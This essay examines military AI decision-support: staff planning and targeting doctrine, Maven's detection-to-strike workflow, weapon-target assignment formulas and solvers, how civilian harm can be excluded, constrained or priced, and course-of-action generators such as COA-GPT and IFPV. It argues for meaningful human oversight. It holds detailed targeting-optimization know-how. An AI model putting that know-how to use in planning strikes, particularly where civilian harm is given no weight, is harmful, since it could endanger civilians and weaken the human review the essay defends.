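# AI-Generated Military Options and Weapon-Target Pairing: The Case for Human Oversight

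## Military options, weapon pairing and the human decision

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades to track units and compute artillery fire. Newer systems also propose what to do. Some generate courses of action (COAs), each a complete option for achieving a mission that covers which forces do what, where, when and in what order. Others perform weapon-target pairing, which means choosing which available weapon or unit to use against which target. In both cases, an officer receives a proposal, often a ranked list of options, and approves, changes or rejects it.

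The argument over human oversight is about whether an officer's final approval makes the plan or the strike any safer, and whether it leaves someone who can fairly be held responsible for what follows. The answers depend on where the software is used in a headquarters' work.

### How a staff plans

Staffs in the US Army and most NATO armies plan in roughly the same way. They begin with mission analysis, which establishes what the higher headquarters wants done, what forces and time are available, what limits apply, and what the staff knows or only assumes about the enemy. Next they develop several courses of action. Each must be feasible with the available forces, keep likely losses acceptable, and differ enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. Officers then wargame each option, playing out their own moves and the enemy's replies turn by turn to find where the plan fails.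 They compare the remaining options against criteria such as speed, risk and supply. The commander chooses one, or combines two, and the staff writes the orders.

Planning a military operation by hand takes hours or days. New software is meant to handle the middle steps of developing, wargaming and comparing options. Through its Thunderforge program, the Pentagon is seeking tools that draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and set out the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each, DefenseScoop (2025) reported at the program's launch. COA-GPT, an experimental Army Research Laboratory system, aims to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds", according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

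Some military use of AI to generate options is already routine. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), Gen. Randall Reed of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, described using AI to generate options for Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear arsenal. Adm. Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, said a human would stay in the loop for nuclear decisions.

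### The targeting cycle

Planning settles what a force is trying to achieve, and targeting settles what it will strike to get there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out American targeting as a cycle of six phases, some of which can overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Analysts study the enemy's systems, develop individual targets and build a prioritized list.
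3. Specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect on each target, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, amends or rejects the list, and planners assign forces to targets.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

Weapon-target pairing happens in the third phase, where doctrine calls it weaponeering, and becomes an assignment of forces in the fourth. It is the second place where software now makes recommendations. The inputs include the target's size and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and the altitude, range and angle at which a weapon would arrive. The Joint Chiefs warn that the resulting estimates hold only for the conditions that went into them, and that small changes in the target can make them inaccurate. They also say that when a strike could kill or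 injure civilians, the decision to authorize it may not rest on casualty estimates alone.

Several checks come earlier, in the second phase. Intelligence agencies can vet a target, which means checking whether it is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. Every target on the list must pass validation, which in targeting means confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. (Engineers use "validation" to mean showing that software's output is good enough for its real use.) A separate no-strike list contains protected places such as hospitals and schools.

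How much scrutiny a target receives depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up or change during current operations, usually within a 24-hour window. The same general standards of rigor apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs accept that the file on a dynamic target may be less detailed when the target is attacked. Officers therefore have the least information for checking a recommendation when they also have the least time to check it.

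### Maven, from detection to strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main data-fusion and targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google worked on it until employee protests led the company to withdraw in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved in March 2026 to give the system permanent funding as a "program of record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

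A Maven user works from a map that combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence with the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS that takes the number from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

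Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir conference on March 12, 2026, in a talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*. The user turns a detection into a nominated target with three mouse clicks. The target then appears on a board whose columns track its progress to completion. A tool labeled the AI Asset Tasking Recommender searches the available units and ranks them by criteria that the user can adjust, including time to target, fuel and munitions. The top match in the demonstration could reach its target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The user selects a unit, orders the strike, watches the result through the same sensors and records the damage. Stanley said the sequence had once taken hours and required eight or nine separate systems.

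Stanley called the ranking step "course of action generation", but planners would call it weapon-target pairing, because it assigns a unit to a target and does not produce a plan for a force. The label can mislead because the two functions need separate evidence. Maven also has some ability to generate courses of action in the fuller sense, using large language models. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports a Pentagon spokesperson's statement that the system can sift intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work inside Maven. After a contract dispute in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their military products.

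In practice, a request goes through a chain of command, though the demonstration makes approval look like one person's click. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the version of Maven developed by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps supports that routing. Stanley's ten-minute talk also omitted the legal validation and civilian-harm estimate that doctrine requires before a strike. Stanley did not say whether staffs do these inside Maven or alongside it, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of the system's output in the war with Iran.

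### How much, how fast

The best-known figures come from that war, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. One of that day's strikes hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people. The White House later counted over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total, and Stanley has repeated it. These figures count targets struck, but they do not show how many strikes began as a Maven recommendation or how many recommendations officers refused, which would be the most useful number for judging oversight.

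Another widely quoted claim is that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS repeats the claim from Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The 20 people worked in the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labor, but it doesn't show whether a smaller cell makes more or fewer mistakes.

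Probasco also records that army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets chosen and those dismissed. By March 2026 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Turning a recommendation into a decision takes a reviewer's time. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations equally and did nothing else for the hour, each would have 72 seconds per target.

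### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and the person can only watch and stop it. For example, a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless the crew halts it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Decision support does not meet that definition because a person makes the decision.

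Officers disagree about whether Maven is a weapon. A Cipher Brief review of Manson's book quotes a Navy officer who thinks soldiers should train on Maven as if it were a weapons system whenever they use it for decisions up to and including engagement. The reviewer agrees about the training but doubts that this makes Maven a weapon.

Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir representatives that parts of the platform behind Maven can be automated so that a person approves a target and the software makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot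 only had to release the missile.

By the definitions above, both examples have a human in the loop, and the software counts as decision support because nothing fires without approval. But if the approver sees only the target, that person decides only that it may be attacked, and the software chooses the weapon, where it is fired from and when. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, each candidate weapon needs its own estimate of civilian harm, which the commander uses to judge whether the harm would be out of proportion to the military gain. Someone who approves the target before the software picks the weapon does so without the estimate needed for that legal judgment. The pilot, by contrast, has the final say over the shot but may know little about the target beyond what the message contained.

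Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what the person approves. If the person approves a type of vehicle and the software finds and attacks each example, the system is an autonomous weapon. If the person approves a list of fifty specific vehicles, the human is still in the loop, even if the approval took one click. The definitions cover where approval falls in the sequence, but not how long the person looked, what was on the screen, or whether refusing was a realistic option. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Stanley expects the opposite, and told a conference in May 2026 that a human who adds context and legal intent to the machine's speed would "drastically reduce the errors".

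### The case for oversight in four premises

The case for keeping a person between the recommendation and the strike, with real power to refuse, rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can fully validate the software. Engineers can verify that a program meets its specification, but they cannot show in advance that its output will be good enough in the conditions of an actual war.
2. The software's errors reach the strike. A wrong label, an outdated record or a bad ranking passes through the later steps of the process and affects what gets hit.
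3. A human check removes a worthwhile share of those errors, enough to justify the time it takes.
4. Accountability needs a person who had the knowledge, the time and the authority to decide otherwise. Without one there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The safety argument depends on all of the first three. If reviewers catch almost no errors, adding a reviewer would not help, and software that nobody can validate and errors that reach the strike are reasons to restrict the software instead. The accountability argument rests on the fourth and could hold even if reviewers rarely caught errors, although it would be odd to blame an officer who had no way to see the mistake.

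## How software pairs weapons with targets

Operations researchers call weapon-target pairing the weapon-target assignment problem. Manne's *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958) introduced it as a relative of the problem of assigning staff to jobs, with the complication that a weapon may miss. According to Kline's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* (2018), most work since then has concerned missile defense, which pairs interceptors with incoming missiles. Kline's survey of the field also appeared as Kline, Ahner and Hill's *The weapon-target assignment problem* (2019).

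The basic formula for pairing weapons with targets has no term for whether a target is a civilian site such as a school. Defenders don't need one when the targets are incoming missiles, but planners can apply the same mathematics to strikes on the ground, where the distinction matters a great deal.

### The formula

In the basic, static version, the planner knows every target and every weapon at the start, and all the weapons fire in a single round. The software searches for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

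$$\min \; \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for each weapon } i, \quad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

- $j$ labels a particular target.
- $i$ labels a particular weapon.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, a number for how much its destruction matters.
- $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability, the chance that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$ if fired at it.
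- $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 if it does not. The software chooses only these numbers.

The term $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that target $j$ survives weapon $i$. The exponent is 0 for any weapon not assigned to the target, so that weapon contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying the factors gives the chance that the target survives everything fired at it, and multiplying that by $V_j$ gives the value expected to survive. The software adds this up over all targets. The condition on the right limits each weapon to at most one target.

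Multiplying the chances of survival assumes that weapons miss independently of each other. Suppose two infrared-guided missiles each have a kill probability of 0.8. The formula gives the target a 4 percent chance of surviving both. But if the missiles always hit in clear air and always miss in cloud, and it is cloudy a fifth of the time, the target's real chance of survival is 20 percent.

The values and kill probabilities both come from outside the solver, the part of the software that searches for the best assignment. In air defense, the values are based on an earlier step called threat assessment. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes models that classify the type of aircraft or missile and infer its intent from its trajectory and its distance from the defended zone. In a ground campaign, someone has to turn the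 commander's priorities into numbers. Kill probabilities can come from reference data on weapon effects, and Kline describes one algorithm that uses the American reference, the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manual.

Pairing software already separated fact-finding from solving in the 1980s. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the Reagan-era American missile-defense program, describes a set of pairing algorithms that depended on a separate "situation assessment module" for their inputs.

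The formula leaves out civilians, the law and any future need for the weapons. Because it ignores future need, and every extra shot with some chance of success lowers the expected surviving value, the best solution normally fires every weapon. Pytlak and colleagues use a version that requires firing every weapon, but they note that no real force would do this when it has many more weapons than targets. They suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) defines such a penalty, and states the main problem as maximizing expected damage instead of minimizing expected surviving value.

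### A small example

Take two weapons, A and B, and two targets. Target 1 has a value of 10 and target 2 a value of 6. The kill probabilities are:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weapon B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If both weapons fire, there are four possible assignments:

| Assignment | Calculation | Expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| A to 1, B to 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 | 4.4 |
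| A to 2, B to 1 | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Both to 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 6 | 7.0 |
| Both to 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 10.72 |

The solver recommends sending A to target 1 and B to target 2. Holding a weapon back would leave more value standing. The 4.4 is the average value left standing across the possible outcomes, and no single strike would leave exactly that amount. There is a 48 percent chance of destroying both targets and an 8 percent chance of destroying neither.

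### Finding the best pairing

A person can check four options by hand, but the number of options grows very quickly as weapons and targets are added. If each of 20 weapons is fired at one of 20 targets, there are 20 to the power of 20 possible assignments, or about 10 to the power of 26. Kline cites a test in which a program that tried every assignment took 13 minutes for nine weapons and eight targets. Adding one more target raised that to almost 44 minutes.

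Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem meets a given standard, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an answer in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. The result concerns the worst cases, though, and many practical cases are manageable.

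Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003) that no exact method of the time could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. They then solved cases with 80 of each using branch and bound. The program splits the possible assignments into groups and calculates a limit on how good any assignment in each group could be. If that limit is worse than a solution already found, the program discards the whole group without examining its members.

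In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved a much larger problem on a laptop, with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets. Their program works with packages, each a set of weapons aimed at one target. It starts with a few packages and adds another only when it calculates that the package could improve the plan, so it never has to list the enormous number of possible packages. When Pytlak and colleagues ran this method on a desktop computer, it took about half a second for 400 weapons and 400 targets, and about three minutes for 10,000 of each. A surplus of weapons makes the search harder. For 5,000 targets, the time rose from 22 seconds with 5,000 weapons to almost 20 minutes with 7,500.

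Before exact solvers became this fast, most researchers settled for approximate ones, including genetic algorithms, neural networks and programs modeled on ant colonies. The simplest approach, called greedy, makes the most valuable pairing, updates the values of the remaining pairings and repeats. It finds the best overall assignment when all weapons are equally effective against any given target, but can miss it when they differ. In one of Kline's examples, weapon 1 is worth 10 against target 1 and 8 against target 2, while weapon 2 is worth 9 and 6. With one weapon per target, the greedy method pairs weapon 1 with target 1, which leaves weapon 2 for target 2 and gives a total of 16. The other arrangement gives 17.

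This matters for tools such as Maven's Asset Tasking Recommender, which ranked units for a single target in Stanley's demonstration. A staff that accepts the top-ranked unit for each target in turn follows a greedy method, and may use up a unit needed more for a later target. Greedy methods remain attractive where communication is poor. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts one for many agents that must limit how many messages they send each other.

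An exact solver stops only when it has ruled out every better assignment, so its answer comes with a proof of optimality, but that proof still needs checking. Kline reports that BARON, a commercial solver, had a false optimality rate of roughly 21 percent on the standard formula, declaring answers optimal when they were not. Rewriting the formula with logarithms made BARON more reliable. Engineers can also check an answer by comparing independent methods on the same case. On a problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets, the three methods that Pytlak and colleagues tested agreed to within a hundredth of a percent.

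### Targets that appear over time

The dynamic version of the problem adds time. In the "shoot-look-shoot" form, a force fires some of its weapons, observes which targets survived and fires again. In the two-stage form, the planner must decide how many weapons to keep back for a second wave of targets, knowing only a probability distribution for its size and makeup.

A program could in principle find the best policy by working backward from every possible future. But with 100 targets, each either dead or alive, there are more than 10^30 possible combinations in each round, too many to work through. Pytlak and colleagues use a shortcut called receding-horizon control. The program plans all remaining rounds as if nothing unexpected will happen, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again.

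They compared this with firing everything at once, simulating each approach 200 times. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, about 40 targets survived either way, but those left after the dynamic plan's three rounds were worth only about half as much in total. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, the dynamic plan did no better, since almost any plan uses every weapon on a worthwhile target.

Pytlak and colleagues cite the random arrival of new targets as a reason for their work, but no new targets arrived in these tests. The simulation also reported correctly after each round which targets were dead. In a war, a mistaken damage report would lead the software to assign a second weapon to a wreck or leave a live launcher off the target list. Pytlak and colleagues describe the version of the problem with real uncertainty about the future as an open one.

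Learning-based methods are meant to handle that uncertainty directly. One approach trains a neural network to estimate how much a stock of weapons will be worth later, so the program does not have to trace every possible future. Pytlak and colleagues put the computing time at several hours for 60 weapons and 60 targets, but that figure comes from a 2000 source, and current hardware would do better. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model for dynamic assignment. Neither method provides the proof that an exact solver does, so a staff that uses them gains flexibility but loses a guarantee about the arithmetic.

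### When the inputs are wrong

Suppose that weapon A in the small example is infrared-guided and that cloud has moved in. The mistake that follows is realistic, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that an AI in an Air Force trial proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The database still gives A a kill probability of 0.8 against target 1, but the true figure is now 0.2. The recommended pairing leaves 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.4 = 10.4, while swapping the weapons would have left 6.8, as before. The solver has recommended the third best of the four options, although its proof of optimality is still correct for the numbers it received.

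A smaller error can also change the right answer, because the swap is better whenever A's true kill probability against target 1 is below 0.56.

Now suppose the weather is clear but target 2 is really a school. The solver still assigns weapon B to target 2, and the expected value left is still 4.4, because the solver was given only a value of 6 and a kill probability of 0.6 for the building. A reviewer could not detect the mistake from the pairing, because any value for target 2 between 2 and 28 produces the same recommendation. The output would look equally sensible for a truck, a headquarters, or a school mislabeled as either.

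Correcting the building's value to zero would help in this case, because the solver would then assign both weapons to target 1. But a value of zero means only that destroying the building gains nothing. If the problem requires every weapon to be fired, the solver could still assign a weapon to the building when no useful target is left for it.

A proof of optimality is therefore a form of verification. It shows that the solver found the best answer to the problem as stated, but gives no evidence that the values, probabilities or labels were correct. Validation has to test those inputs against real-world conditions. Researchers have mostly set that task aside. Kline observes that much of the literature ignores the sensors and "assumes the defender's omniscience".

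Some researchers have tried to relax this assumption. Pytlak and colleagues cite models that allow for uncertain kill probabilities, and Kline cites others that multiply the kill probability by the chance that a sensor detects the target. Such models can help with the cloud. If a planner enters a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for weapon A against target 1 and asks for the pairing with the best worst case, the solver will choose the swap. The swap guarantees an expected 6.8 in any weather, which is 2.4 less than the original pairing would achieve on a clear day. This works because someone anticipated cloud and supplied the range. The school is a harder case because the error concerns what the building is, and a sensor may detect a building perfectly even when its label is wrong.

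### Civilian harm as a limit or a price

Engineers can add civilian harm to the formula in three ways. The strictest is exclusion, which fixes $x_{ij}$ at 0 for every weapon $i$ against a protected place $j$, so the software cannot assign the strike whatever the gain elsewhere. This suits a no-strike list, since the law of war forbids attacks on civilians as such, however useful the result. Exclusion would have saved the school in the example only if the school was on the list.

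The other two methods deal with harm near a lawful target. Both need an estimate $c_{ij}$ of the civilian casualties expected if weapon $i$ strikes target $j$. A constraint sets a limit $C$ and rejects every plan that exceeds it:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le C$$

A cost instead adds a penalty to the sum that the solver is minimizing, with a price $\lambda$ for each expected casualty:

$$\min \; \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

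The mathematics is not a major obstacle to adding limits to the pairing. Ahuja and colleagues write that their algorithms can easily accommodate extra limits, such as a maximum number of weapons per target, and *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) adds constraints for weapons that interfere with each other. Pytlak and colleagues found constraints much easier to add to a slower method than to Bertsimas and Paskov's. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, the slower method took 0.87 seconds instead of 0.54. That difference is a weak reason to leave out limits on civilian harm, although the tests included no such limits and adding them might lengthen the search.

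Limits and prices can lead to different strikes. Return to the two weapons in clear weather, and suppose that target 2 is a lawful target with homes nearby. Weapon B, the less precise, would cause three expected casualties there and weapon A one. Strikes on target 1 would cause none. Three of the four assignments are worth considering:

| Assignment | Expected value left | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
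| A to 1, B to 2 | 4.4 | 3 |
| A to 2, B to 1 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Both to 1 | 7.0 | 0 |

With a limit of three casualties, the solver keeps its original plan. With a limit of one, it swaps the weapons, and with a limit of zero, it sends both to target 1. If the engineer instead sets a penalty for each casualty, the solver keeps the original plan when the penalty is below about 0.87 and sends both weapons to target 1 when it is higher. It never chooses the swap, whatever the penalty. An engineer who uses a penalty instead of a limit has therefore already removed an option that a commander might have wanted.

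Each method also contains a moral judgment. A penalty of 0.8 per expected civilian casualty treats destroying target 1, which has a value of 10, as worth 12.5 expected civilian casualties. Few commanders would sign a document that stated such a rate, but the solver can't apply a penalty without one. A limit on casualties avoids setting a rate, but the solver then gives no weight to casualties within the limit, so it will choose a plan with more of them for even a tiny military advantage.

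A single limit for the whole plan lets one strike use up the entire allowance, whereas the law requires harm to be weighed against military gain for each attack. A limit for each target is closer to this legal test, but one fixed number still cannot reflect how much a particular target matters on a given day.

Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016), in *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, designed an algorithm that reduces both civilian harm and overkill, meaning damage beyond what the commander asked for. They conclude that the gain from less collateral damage "decisively overcompensates" for the less efficient use of weapons. Many people would agree, but the comparison requires a common scale for wasted munitions and harm to civilians. Computation cannot supply that scale, so someone has to choose it before the solver runs. Leaving civilian harm out of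 the formula is also a choice, because it gives that harm a weight of zero.

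## How software generates and ranks courses of action

A weapon-pairing solver starts with a fixed list of weapons and targets and a formula that defines the best assignment. Planning software has no such list or formula, so it has to generate options and then judge which is better. A battalion ordered to take a hill, for example, can attack from the front, go around, wait for night or ask for artillery first, and each choice leads to others. Researchers have used simulation, reinforcement learning and language models for this, and the newest systems combine these methods.

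### From an order to a set of options

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how a complete planning system could work. The design, co-written by Park, a lieutenant colonel in South Korea's defense ministry, follows the steps of a human staff. A language model extracts the tasks, purpose and limits from the higher headquarters' order. Other models map the terrain and weather and mark the enemy's positions. The system then generates options, wargames each against the enemy's most likely plan, and recommends one based on its chance of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander keeps final authority.

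The system's map uses solid lines for enemy units that sensors have found and dashed lines for units whose positions it has estimated. It bases these estimates on the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. If the enemy ignores its own doctrine, the system will wargame every option against an inaccurate picture of the enemy.

Park and colleagues write that current AI can "generate all possible CoA options" once it has the routes, the enemy positions and the friendly forces. They did not build or test the system, and the claim cannot be literally true. A force of 16 units facing a river with four bridges can be assigned to those bridges in about 4.3 billion ways, before anyone chooses a time or a target, so every real generator produces only a small sample of the possible plans.

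### Wargaming each option many times

In the simulation method, a program creates candidate plans by varying routes, timing and each unit's tasks. It runs each plan through a simulated battle many times, keeps the plans that score best, and may alter those and test them again. The simulator has rules for movement, detection and damage, and uses random numbers to decide whether each shot hits. The same plan can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the program ranks plans by their average results.

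The number of runs limits how small a difference the ranking can detect. If a plan succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, its true success rate in that simulator is probably between 50 and 70 percent. A second plan that succeeds in 65 of 100 could easily be worse. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error shrinks to about one percentage point either way. Extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how the plan performs in the simulator. If the simulated enemy stays in its trenches and the real one counterattacks, that estimate will be wrong for the real battle no matter how many runs there are.

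### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning program starts with a policy, a rule that turns the current situation into an order for each unit. At first the orders are close to random. The program plays a simulated battle, receives points for the result, and adjusts the policy so that orders that led to high scores become more likely. It repeats this many times. One system used for comparison in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) needed 112,000 simulated battles to reach its best performance. Once trained, such a program gives orders quickly, but it has learned to fight with particular forces on a particular map, and changing either can mean training it again.

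The points determine what the program learns. In this scenario, a force had to cross a river and destroy the defenders. It earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and 10 for each of its own units destroyed. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed therefore earns a net 10 points, while a unit that stays on its own side earns nothing. This scoring can teach the program to sacrifice units. A commander might accept that trade-off, but the researchers set it when they wrote the scoring rules.

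### Language models given doctrine and a situation

COA-GPT replaced the long training with a written prompt. Goecks and Waytowich told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that it was a military commander's assistant and gave it a few sentences of doctrine listing the forms of maneuver, such as flank attack and envelopment, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. They added the mission, the positions of the bridges, and the type and location of every unit on both sides. The model had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

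The model also had to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suited to the mission and different from the others. A staff applies similar tests to its own options. But the model wrote both the plan and the case for it, so an officer should read the explanation as advocacy, not as the result of a check.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 defenders that mostly held fixed positions. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version beat the reinforcement-learning programs on average. After human comments, the best version's average score was 3.4 percent below a human expert's.

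COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert and the reinforcement-learning programs could steer their units throughout the battle.

The human comments account for some of the final score. They were the same two instructions every time, and they contained much of the tactical thinking. One told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, and the other sent a scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. GPT-4 is also long outdated, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. Still, COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, and a staff could change the forces or the map without any retraining.

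### A planner paired with a simulated enemy

A language model can write a plan that reads well but sends an aircraft beyond its range or fires missiles it doesn't have. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, designed a system to catch such mistakes by dividing the work:

1. The Pathfinder proposes routes that avoid known threats.
2. The Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each route.
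3. The Planner turns the routes into timed orders for bombers and fighters.
4. The Validator checks the orders against fixed rules and returns any that break them for repair.

The finished plan then goes into a simulator, where another language model controls the air defenses. Huang and colleagues trained that model on simulated battles to predict where the attacking aircraft would go next, giving extra weight to the bombers. The attackers must follow their plan to the end, so the test measures the plan rather than their ability to improvise.

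In simulation, IFPV succeeded in 86 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent when a language model wrote the whole plan in one step, a relative improvement of 19.4 percent. Average aircraft losses, reported as "operational cost," fell from 2.28 to 1.33 per run, a reduction of 41.7 percent. If each success rate comes from 100 runs, the standard number given by Huang and colleagues, the gain of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

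Those figures also come from tests against a simpler defender that made no predictions. Against the predicting defender, IFPV's plans succeeded in 61 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent for the next best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The battles took place on a flat map and lasted at most 20 simulated seconds. Dividing the work did not always help. Without the Pathfinder, success fell to 65 percent, which was worse than asking for the plan in one step.

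Huang and colleagues also ran seven plans against three versions of the defender. The results for three of the plans show how much a score depends on the simulated enemy:

| Success rate | Defender without predictions | Predicting defender, ordinary training | Predicting defender, extra weight on bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| Plan 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| Plan 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |

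Plan 3 was the best of the seven against the first defender and the worst against the second. Chance may explain some of the differences, but a commander who saw only "84 percent" would not know that the figure applied to one particular opponent.

In a final comparison, a language model and human experts each ranked seven plans before the simulator did. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were reversed. The language model did less well, ranking one plan fourth that the simulator put sixth. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that plans need simulation, but it is also good evidence for the experts' judgment. If the plans have the same numbers in both tests, it is also puzzling that the simulator ranked Plan 7 last, since that plan had the highest success rate against the strongest defender.

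### Ranking by weighted criteria

Once software has several options, it usually scores each one on a few criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a staff scores two options from 1 to 5, with higher numbers always better, so that a 5 for civilian risk means very little risk:

| | Speed | Risk to own force | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
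| Option B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for risk to the force and 0.2 for risk to civilians, the totals are:

- Option A: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8
- Option B: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7

A comes first. Moving 0.1 of the weight from speed to civilians makes the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A's total then falls to 3.5 and B's rises to 3.9, so B comes first, although neither plan has changed. If the weight on risk to the force stays at 0.3, the two options tie when speed has a weight of 0.48, so A would have lost if someone had chosen 0.47 instead of 0.5. B would also have won with the original weights if A had scored 1 for civilian risk instead of 2.

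The weights express how much danger to soldiers and civilians a faster operation is worth. The commander should make that judgment, but engineers may make it first by setting the defaults. IFPV's overall score, for example, rises with mission success and falls with losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned route, but it has no term for civilians. Maven's tasking tool lets users adjust its ranking criteria. Adjustable weights give the commander control, but they also let an officer change the numbers until a favorite option comes first. Staff can prevent this by recording the weights before they see the totals.

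Like the casualty penalty in weapon pairing, a weighted total allows trade-offs, so enough speed can make up for high civilian risk. A limit, such as a minimum score of 3 for civilian risk, would rule out option A regardless of the weights.

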